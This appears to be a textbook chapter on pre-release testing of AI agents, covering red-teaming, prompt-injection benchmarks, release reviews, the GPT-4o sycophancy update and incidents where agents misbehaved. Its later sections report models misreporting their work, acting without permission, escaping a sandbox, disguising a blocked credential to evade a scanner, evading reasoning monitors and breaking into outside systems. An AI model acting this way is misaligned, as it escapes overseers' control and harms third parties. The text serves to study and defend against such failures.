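The test group should therefore run its final tests through the same chat window that customers use, with the released model, each customer's instructions, the filters, and a copy of the payment software. These tests need far fewer conversations than the main test. If someone has left out a filter, and that causes a failure in one conversation in 100, the testers should see about 30 failures in 3,000 conversations before any customer does. Three thousand conversations are too few to establish that serious failures are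 rarer than one in 100,000.

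## Testing against deliberate attack

To test an agent against someone who keeps trying until it fails, a company needs a red team, a group of people or programs assigned to make a system fail before others do. The tests described so far don't include such an attacker. A red team usually reports an attack success rate, which can be either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attackers who succeed within a fixed number of attempts. The two can differ greatly for the same model, so readers need to know how the team ran the test to interpret the rate.

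### Describing the attacker

Before the test, the company has to decide what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. For the example company's agent, one attacker might be a customer who wants a refund the shop doesn't owe. Another might be an outsider who wants customers' addresses and hides instructions in a file the agent will read. Each needs a separate test, because the customer sees every reply and can adapt, while the outsider may never learn what the agent did with the file.

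Hidden instructions are especially dangerous because one attack can reach many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could affect every agent that summarises it. Any agent that can both read private data and act for a user is exposed, and the example company's agent does both.

Red-team members who can read the agent's standing instructions will find faults faster than an outsider. In some of its tests, Anthropic deliberately gives the attacker similar advantages, letting it practise on the exact test scenarios and make many attempts at each. Real attackers usually know less about their target and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. A poor result may therefore overstate the danger, but a good result is more reassuring than one against a weaker attacker.

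The company also has to decide which safeguards to switch on during testing. Jailbreaks are requests designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI measures its main model's resistance to them without the filters used in its products, which shows how much protection would remain if the filters failed. Customers use a better protected system than the one tested, because it includes the filters and OpenAI also searches for abuse afterwards. A release review needs results for both the model alone and the complete product.

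The red team needs a closed copy of the service with pretend money and invented customers. In 2026, several companies' models broke into real systems during tests (see the section on approving each stage of release). Google has built a closed environment that imitates websites and long exchanges with users, so it can test agents without exposing the public internet to them.

### Who does the attacking

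Staff are the easiest red team to organise because they know the product and can see secret material, but they may share the builders' assumptions. Hired experts bring methods that the company hasn't thought of, although they need time to learn the product. Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat old attacks on every new version. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to test its models and to train them to resist attacks.

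The public can take part through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty can show that a flaw exists but not how often attacks succeed, because nobody reports the attempts that failed. The reward also has to compete with what a thief could make from the flaw. If exploiting it would bring in a hundred false refunds of $80 each, a $200 reward will attract mainly honest people. The example company could start before release by inviting a few dozen outsiders to attack the closed copy.

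Google (2025) described two internal teams in a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI Red Team combines security and AI specialists, who use what Google knows about real attackers to imitate them. Its Content Adversarial Red Team looks for ways to make products generate harmful material, and uses Google's own AI tools to try more attacks. Google has also run a bug bounty since November 2010, which now explicitly covers AI products, and it takes part in public hacking events.

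Google says its content team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, or about seven a week, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. A separate Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of systems, such as advanced agents and assistants that draw on a user's personal data. The number of exercises indicates considerable effort, but not how often the teams succeeded or what Google changed as a result.

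Outside companies including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed Gemini 3 for Google. Google also gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Google's report to the OECD gives more detail about the testing of an older model, Gemini 1.5. Outside groups designed their own methods, and some worked full-time while others worked one or two days a week. Some attacked the model by hand and described what they found, and others built automated tests that produced numerical results. A group that worked one day a week for a month would have had about four days, so a review should record each group's hours next to its findings.

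A company can also check whether its agent is becoming harder to attack by recording how long skilled testers take to find their first working attack. If they needed three hours with the last version and need 20 with the new one, the safeguards have probably improved. The comparison is only fair if the testers have similar skill and the same goal and access. Testers who also attacked the last version have had practice, which would tend to shorten their time on the new one and hide some of the improvement.

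### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is 1 minus the chance that they all fail.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

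A company that reports an attack success rate of 1 percent might mean that one attempt in 100 succeeds, or that one attacker in 100 succeeds within 100 attempts. The second result corresponds to about one success in 10,000 attempts, so each attempt is about 100 times less likely to succeed.

In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of the model against strong attacks with hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 percent.

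Such a gap usually arises because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose an attacker tries ten tasks, and the attack succeeds on 10 percent of attempts at one task but never on the other nine. The average success rate is 1 percent per attempt. After 100 attempts at each task, the attacker has almost certainly broken only the weak one, which is 10 percent of the tasks rather than the 63 percent that the formula predicts.

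The formula gives too low a figure when attackers learn from their attempts. An attacker who studies each refusal may have a much better chance on the fortieth attempt than on the first, and one who finds a working trick can use it again or publish it. Monitoring can help the defender if the company blocks an account after several suspicious attempts and the attacker can't open another.

An attack success rate can depend heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios, trying to get the model to follow hidden instructions. It succeeded in 9.26 percent of all attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78 percent). If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least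 once in all 40.

How effective a safeguard looks also depends on whether one counts successful attempts or broken scenarios. When Anthropic switched on additional checks for hidden instructions in what the model reads, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by more than three-quarters, from 9.26 to 2.05 percent. But the number of scenarios the attacker broke fell by less than half, to 18. A company worried about a single determined attacker should pay more attention to the number of broken scenarios.

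### Published rates and whether they can be compared

Anthropic and OpenAI have published results on a benchmark that Gray Swan created with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to make agents follow hidden instructions, for instance to leak data, destroy files or make payments. Anthropic reports results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for 1,810 attacks.

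The rates below are estimates of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Safeguards during the test | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General filters on, special checks for hidden instructions off | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
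| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Those on the public service, if any | 9.2% | Anthropic |

The Gemini figure comes from a competitor, although Gray Swan ran the test. Google's *Progress Report* says Gemini 3 resists hidden instructions better than before, but gives no rate. The figures in the table date from early September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

These rates are only roughly comparable, because the sets of attacks and the safeguards differ slightly. People in the competitions also tailored their attacks to particular models, which makes those models look worse than others on the benchmark, so Anthropic leaves them out. Fable's filters can also pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in about 23 percent of the runs. This made little difference, because attacks succeeded about equally rarely against both models. Such differences could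 explain the gap between 8.5 and 9.2 percent, but probably not the gap between 1.0 and 8.5 percent.

Even results for the same model can be hard to compare. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0 percent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and was reporting 4.8 percent.

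OpenAI's own automated tests with hidden instructions found a much lower failure rate than Gray Swan's. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of queries, up from 96.23 percent. If attempts were independent, a 0.21 percent failure rate would give about a 3 percent chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts. The number of attempts therefore explains only part of the difference from Gray Swan's 8.5 percent, and the choice of attacks probably explains much of the rest.

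Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A retailer whose agent clicks through an old stock-keeping program would therefore learn very little from the programming result.

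### How a good result can mislead

Known attacks are useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned, but a model can resist all of them and still fail against a new one. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks but worse against the automated attacker, which had 200 attempts per scenario. When both models were allowed to reason first, the attacker succeeded in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 27 against Opus 5. It succeeded in seven against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A company choosing among these three models by the fixed set alone would have picked Fable 5.1, which did worst against the automated attacker.

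Gray Swan had trained that attacker on the same scenarios but against earlier Claude models, and used it unchanged against the new ones. An attacker trained directly on Fable 5.1 might have succeeded in more scenarios.

Old attacks can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks from prompts that attack programs had generated to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models do badly on it, so some of the new model's advantage comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI has also retired two older tests of hidden instructions because recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

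A test that gives the attacker too little time can make a model look more robust than it is. With 200 attempts per scenario, the automated attacker broke Sonnet 5 with reasoning on in seven of 40 scenarios, though only 0.3 percent of its attempts succeeded. At that rate, ten attempts per scenario would have produced about one success in 400 attempts, and the model would have looked almost unbreakable.

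A test in which every attack fails also doesn't rule out later attacks succeeding. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, that result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios, and attackers can look for scenarios unlike those tested.

If a company tests its model with the same attacker it trained the model against, a good score may mean only that the model has learned to recognise that attacker's habits. To try to avoid this, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it did not use in training. It also uses separate attackers that can adapt over several messages and differ considerably from those used in training. GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models against these separate attackers, which is stronger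 evidence of general resistance than its score on the familiar attacks.

A red team also needs to check whether an agent refuses legitimate requests, since an agent that refuses every refund would pass any test that only counts refunds granted wrongly. The test should therefore include honest requests that resemble attacks, such as one from a customer who has lost access to the email address on the order. Anthropic does this for its programming agent, with 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, each repeated ten times. Without additional safeguards, Opus 5 refused 83.6 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7 percent of the permitted ones. Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests (90.7 percent) but helped with fewer of the permitted ones (96.9 percent).

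Whether a stricter or looser filter is better depends on how harmful a missed attack would be compared with losing a customer. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1's filters would block some harmless cybersecurity work because it wanted a wider safety margin while it improved the filters.

Wrong refusals can greatly outnumber attacks. Suppose the example company has 400 attackers a month who each start 50 conversations, for a total of 20,000. A filter that catches 90 percent of these but also blocks 0.5 percent of the other 9.98 million conversations would stop 18,000 attack conversations and about 50,000 honest ones. Nearly three in four blocked conversations would come from honest customers.

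After Fable 5's release, a researcher claimed to have broken its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the claim would have been easier to settle if both sides had agreed beforehand on what counted as a success. The example company can simply count an attack as successful if the pretend money moves.

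Gray Swan found that it had mislabelled some of its earlier runs as "without thinking". A default setting had changed, which let Claude reason before answering. The example company should save the settings with every result, as it does with the model's version.

### A test plan for the example company

The company claims in writing, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 5 in 100 attackers will cause a serious failure within 50 conversations. If no attacker succeeds, the company needs 59 attackers to support the claim, because the chance of all 59 failing when 5 in 100 attackers can succeed is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. It needs 93 attackers if it decides in advance to accept one success, and 124 if it decides to accept two.

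A test that uses 59 attackers and permits no successes would often reject a good agent. If 1 attacker in 100 would succeed against the agent, it has only about a 55 percent chance of resisting all 59. With 124 attackers and two permitted successes, its chance of passing rises to 87 percent. If each attacker holds 50 six-minute conversations, the larger test takes about 620 hours.

The 124 attackers must work separately. If ten people each play a dozen attackers, or if everyone shares tricks, the company has far fewer than 124 independent results. Running one automated attacker 124 times has the same problem. The people also need to be at least as skilled as the attackers the company expects, because results from 124 beginners would support a claim only about beginners.

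The company should run two separate rounds of attacks, the first to find faults and the second to measure how often attacks succeed. In the first, staff, hired experts and automated attackers share tricks, read the agent's instructions and try the model with and without its filters. They list the faults to repair but don't calculate a success rate. In the second, new attackers who know only what a customer would know work separately on the final build, with the safeguards on. The company then compares their success rate with its claim about the model's robustness.

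If someone succeeds in the second round and the engineers repair the fault, the earlier results describe only the unrepaired agent. The repair may stop only the exact wording that worked, so the attacker who found the fault should try to get round the repair. The company then needs a new group of attackers to test the repaired version, so it has to find more people than the first calculation suggests and book them before it sets the launch date.

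## Turning test results into a release decision

When the example company's tests end, its approving body has to decide whether to release one specific version, and the results rarely all support the same decision. An agent may do well in ordinary use, have uncertain results under changed conditions, and worry a tester who cannot explain exactly why. Members need a file with enough information for them to disagree with the people who want the release, and enough time to read it.

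### What belongs in the review file

The system card for GPT-6 Astra is a useful starting list for a review file. In it, OpenAI covers training data, use by its own staff, resistance to attack, health advice, false statements, alignment (whether a model does what people intend), and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. A review file also needs some things a system card may leave out, because it has to help people decide whether to release the model, whereas a card describes the release to the public.

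| Part of the file | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Proposed release | The exact version, who would get it, what it may do, which safeguards are on, and how to return to the previous version |
| Capability findings | What the agent can do, especially anything new that could cause harm, such as changing the name on a ticket |
| Safeguard findings | How often each safeguard failed in tests, and how many honest requests it blocked |
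| Results for each claim | The wording fixed before testing, the number of tests, the failures, and whether the claim passed |
| Changes for the worse | Everything the new version does less well than the current one, even where it still passes |
| Untested conditions | What nobody tested, why, and how often it will occur in use |
| Dissenting views | Objections in the dissenters' own words, with what would change their minds |

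Dissents and the list of untested conditions are the easiest parts to lose. The release owner usually writes the summary and may, in good faith, reduce a serious warning to "some testers commented on tone." Dissenters should therefore write their own paragraphs, and the head of the test group should write the list of untested conditions. The first page should give the decision requested, every claim that failed or remains uncertain, and every dissent, because some members will read little else.

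### How a safety case links claims to evidence

A safety case turns the test results into an argument that others can challenge. It states a claim, gives the evidence for it, and explains why the evidence is enough. That explanation often includes untested assumptions.

The example company's main claim is that its agent stays within the limit of about 100 serious failures a month. The company argues this by adding up the failures it has already allowed for changed conditions, attacks and everything else, and its evidence is a set of tests for each group.

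The addition also assumes that changed conditions affect 5 percent of conversations. That figure has to come from records of real traffic, because testing the agent cannot establish it. If the true share were 10 percent, changed conditions alone could cause 100 serious failures a month, and the agent would miss the target despite having passed every test.

Sometimes the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the file. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites fixed tests as well as attacks by staff and outsiders. That is the right kind of evidence for comparing two models. But *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to broader claims about the model's alignment, because they rest on scores from simulated everyday tasks. The objection is sound as a general rule, since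 a million conversations about refunds can support a claim about refunds but can't establish that an agent is trustworthy.

The person who writes a safety case usually wants the release, and better tests do not change that. A skilled writer can build a tidy argument that leaves out whatever does not fit. The example company could ask someone outside the project to spend a day writing a one-page argument against the release, using the same file. That person would have to name the claim they dispute, which would give the members something more specific to discuss than general unease.

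OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

### What reviewers should ask, and what they can decide

Members of the approving body rarely have time to repeat a test, but they can find weak points by questioning the people who ran it. These questions suit most files:

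- Is the version in the file exactly the one that customers will get?
- Which result would have led you to recommend against the release? If the team cannot name one, the tests probably had little influence on its recommendation.
- Could two of the good results be wrong for the same reason?
- What does this version do worse than the one customers have now?
- Which untested condition will customers meet first?
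- Who worked on this version and would not release it?
- How long would a fault take to notice, and how long to undo?
- When did the last result arrive? If it came after members had read the file, they need to look again.

The members then have four possible decisions.

| Decision | When it fits | What members should record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports every claim, and no open objection could change the decision | The exact version and the release it covers |
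| Approve with conditions | The company can block, limit or watch the remaining risk | Each condition, its owner, how to check it, and what happens if it is not met |
| Return for work | A particular repair or test could settle the matter | The work, who will do it, and the result required |
| Refuse | The version has a fault that no quick repair or condition would contain, or too little benefit to justify its risk | The reasons, so that the next version's builders know what to change |

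A condition for release should be specific enough for someone to check, such as "return to the old version if more than 15 percent of complaints end in a voucher" rather than "monitor closely." Sending a version back for more work can become a way to avoid deciding, so members who send the same version back a second time should have to give a new reason. If they cannot agree, customers keep the current version.

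### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Over April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

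The problem started in training, where OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on a mix of signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

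OpenAI then ran fixed tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a trial with a small number of users, they seemed to like the new version.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers worked on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

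OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable figures against the testers' impressions. It went ahead with the release because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of approval that the trial counted. A fault in the training signal could therefore also improve the trial's results. The testers' unease was vague, but they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

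Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault in its manner, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 31 percent. That is too low to refuse the update, but it easily justifies spending two days finding out what bothers them. If a tester can produce ten conversations that feel wrong, the company can start building a test from them.

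OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, realised something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Only the second of OpenAI's two accounts mentioned the expert testers. In the first, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised better training, more tests and more chances for users to try models early. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Someone who read only the first would have taken the affair for a training error, without learning that staff had expressed doubts before launch.

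In the second account, OpenAI announced several changes to its review:

- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even if the company cannot measure them exactly and the user trial looks good. Someone has to approve the model's behaviour explicitly each time.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy, and the company is improving its other fixed tests and its user trials.
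- Some updates go first to users who volunteer for an early "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI announces small updates too, and lists their known limitations.

The first change matters most, and it is the hardest to apply. If one tester's dislike of a model's tone could stop any update, managers would soon find reasons to ignore testers again. OpenAI did not explain how much unease is enough to stop one. A company could require someone to investigate before launch whenever two experienced testers independently object, without requiring that the launch be refused.

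### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI had a model that was clearly better than its earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but that also had faults the company could measure. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. The launch had been only days or weeks away, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

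The model OpenAI delayed was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It sometimes misinformed users about what it had or had not done, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission and at times used outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, said in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on reporting its work.

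The improvement and one of the faults may have had the same cause. An agent that gives up less easily may also be less inclined to stop and ask. A customer-service agent told to sort out a late parcel might cancel the order, buy a replacement and charge the customer for express delivery. If it then reported only that it had solved the problem, the customer would learn of the charge from their bank statement. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

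OpenAI refused to release this version but returned the base model for further work, keeping it for later members of the GPT-6 family. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to look for the root cause and to reward the right behaviour in further training.

The company also had reasons to look careful that week. It had recently stopped training its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions and reached the internet, although Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent ran on a different model. NPR reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. These circumstances make it hard to tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release at another time, though they don't make the results less real.

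### Comparing the two decisions

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | Some expert testers, after informal conversations with the model | Researchers, during internal tests |
| Evidence for release | Good fixed tests and a good user trial | Better performance on long tasks and in writing |
| Evidence against release | An impression that the behaviour was slightly off | Worse test results than the predecessor's on two kinds of behaviour |
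| Cost of waiting | Probably small, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle | About two and a half to seven weeks before a successor came out, depending on the planned day in October; the lost revenue is not public |
| What remains unknown | How many testers were uneasy, how strongly they objected, and who made the decision | The scores, the level required, who made the decision, and whether the successor met the same standard |

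The 2026 decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits OpenAI's promise to let deception and unreliability block a launch. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, writes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, so the people who objected could cite results. The promise also covered harder cases, in which testers have only an impression to offer. There is still no public case in which OpenAI stopped a release mainly because testers felt uneasy.

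The delay ended on November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The delay may have lost OpenAI some customers, but there is no sign of lasting damage. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its separate pause in training hurt it competitively, but OpenAI gave no figure.

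The release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes OpenAI's earlier refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra's reports omit known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra's, a fault similar to one of the two that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning, according to thezvi. Evidently, OpenAI will release a model that is worse than its predecessor in some respect. It may have judged these faults to be smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or its safeguards to be stronger by November. Outsiders could only check this if OpenAI published both models' scores on the same tests and the level it required for release.

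### Short testing times and late documents

Testers need enough time to answer the questions that a release decision depends on. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

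OpenAI's reply is convincing for tests that a program can run. The example company can simulate several hundred thousand conversations overnight, and another month would add little to the result. But automation helps much less with faults that nobody has thought to test for. If a hidden fault takes skilled testers 40 working days to find on average, and they are equally likely to find it on any day, they have a 95 percent chance of finding it within 120 days and a 12 percent chance within five. More testers would help if they didn't all try the same things.

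Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but published its model card, a document much like a system card, about three weeks later. It called the release experimental, which does not make a harmful answer less harmful, and said it had tested the model beforehand. If it had, its own reviewers may have had everything they needed, but outsiders had to rely on Google's word while people were already using the model.

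A company that publishes its document late may still have reviewed the model on time, but the delay is a reason to ask. When a company lists what it didn't test, it often finds something it should have tested. If it writes the document after launch, it finds this out too late to run the test before release.

At least some reports have since come out more promptly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, the day of the release. It is harder for outsiders to tell how long testing took. A company could show this by publishing, for each release, the dates testers received the final version and finished testing it.

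The example company should send members of its approving body the complete file at least five working days before they meet. If an important result arrives after that, the company should postpone the meeting.

### A mixed file at the example company

Suppose the release owner proposes releasing a new version of the agent to all 200 customers. The claims about consistency and attacks have passed, and the rest of the file contains a strong result, an inconclusive result and a dissent.

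The strong result is for ordinary conversations, where the limit is one serious failure in 316,000. The test group simulated 1.2 million conversations, and its grading program found no serious failure. When testers planted known failures, the program caught four in five, so the 1.2 million conversations count as about 960,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 320,000, which is just within the limit.

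The inconclusive result concerns changed conditions, where the limit is one in 10,000. The test group planned 48,000 conversations and decided beforehand to accept one serious failure, but it found two. In both cases, the payment software was slow, so the agent tried again and refunded the customer twice.

The dissenting tester used to run a complaints desk and thinks the new version gives in too easily when customers are upset. Retailers let the agent decide when to offer a $15 voucher. In 30 complaints that the tester wrote, the new version offered a voucher nine times and the old version three. Offering a voucher breaks no rule, so none of these conversations counts as a serious failure.

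The file also contains the results of a user trial, in which the average customer rating rose from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5. It lists one untested condition, conversations of more than 40 messages, which make up about 0.1 percent of the total, or 10,000 a month.

The head of delivery argues for approval. Two failures in 48,000 conversations is one in 24,000, less than half the permitted rate, and customers prefer the new version. The company loses about $10,000 in savings for every working day it waits.

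The head of delivery is right that the agent probably meets the limit for changed conditions. But the result is also compatible with a serious failure rate as high as one in 7,600. With 500,000 such conversations a month, that would mean about 66 serious failures instead of the 50 allowed, and the monthly total could reach 116. Before seeing the results, the company had asked for 95 percent confidence that the agent met the limit, and the test did not provide it.

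The double refunds would cost little money, though, since even 66 a month at $80 each would come to about $5,300. If a repair took three months, the members could reasonably approve the version on condition that the agent hands a refund to staff whenever the payment software is slow. But engineering can change the software in a day so that it refuses a second refund for the same item.

The dissent has the weakest evidence but the most money at stake. The new version offered vouchers in nine of the 30 test complaints and the old version in three, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. But complaints make up 4 percent of all conversations, or 400,000 a month. If the new version offers vouchers in 30 percent of them instead of 10 percent, it will give away 80,000 more a month, worth $1.2 million, or about $40,000 a day.

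The customer ratings cannot settle the matter, because people who have just received $15 tend to be pleased. OpenAI's user trial in 2025 had the same weakness. A better test is to give both versions the same 500 complaints and count the vouchers each one issues, which takes one night.

The approving body therefore sends the version back for five working days, which costs about $50,000. It asks engineering to make the refund repair and the test group to run the voucher comparison. It also asks for a new test of 63,000 conversations under changed conditions, and will accept at most two serious failures. If the tester is right about the vouchers, releasing the version now would, within two days, cost more than the delay.

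Suppose the old version offers a voucher in 10 percent of the 500 complaints and the new one in 22 percent. The tester was right that the new version offers more vouchers, although the difference is smaller than in the first 30 complaints. The extra vouchers would still cost $720,000 a month. Engineers change the voucher software so that it issues a voucher only if the order shows a late, missing or damaged item.

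The test group then repeats its automated tests on the changed build, partly to check whether the agent now promises vouchers that the software refuses. It finds one serious failure in the 63,000 conversations under changed conditions, none in ordinary use, and vouchers in 9 percent of the complaints. It does not repeat the attack test, because both changes only make the software refuse more payments and so should not help an attacker get money. The members accept this argument and record it so that the auditor can challenge it.

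They approve the release with two conditions. The agent must pass a conversation to staff after 40 messages, because nobody has tested longer conversations. This sends staff about 330 conversations a day, fewer than two per customer company. Operations must also report the voucher rate every morning and restore the old version if it stays above 15 percent of complaints for two days. The 500 complaints become part of the standard tests, since the next version may have the same tendency to please customers.

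## Approving training, staff use, limited release and full release separately

By the time the example company's approving body considers a new version of the agent, researchers have trained it and testers have run it more than a million times. Little can go wrong in those stages for a refund agent that handles pretend money, but more capable models can cause harm outside the company while developers are still training or testing them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, on agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or inventing results.

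### Harm before any release

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused staff use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. By then, some staff had been using the model again for several weeks. In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but pausing the model could not undo the fact that other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

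In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running. A monitor that judged each action separately could have approved every step.

OpenAI's earlier tests had missed these failures, and the company found them by giving the model to a limited group and watching what happened. It then added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. For one of those, "minor" describes the result better than the attempt, because the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out.

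A release review would never have considered the model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws and had switched off some safeguards to reveal their full ability. The models were running as agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Between July 10 and 13, they used credentials they had found online to break into Hugging Face.

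METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board on that server. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

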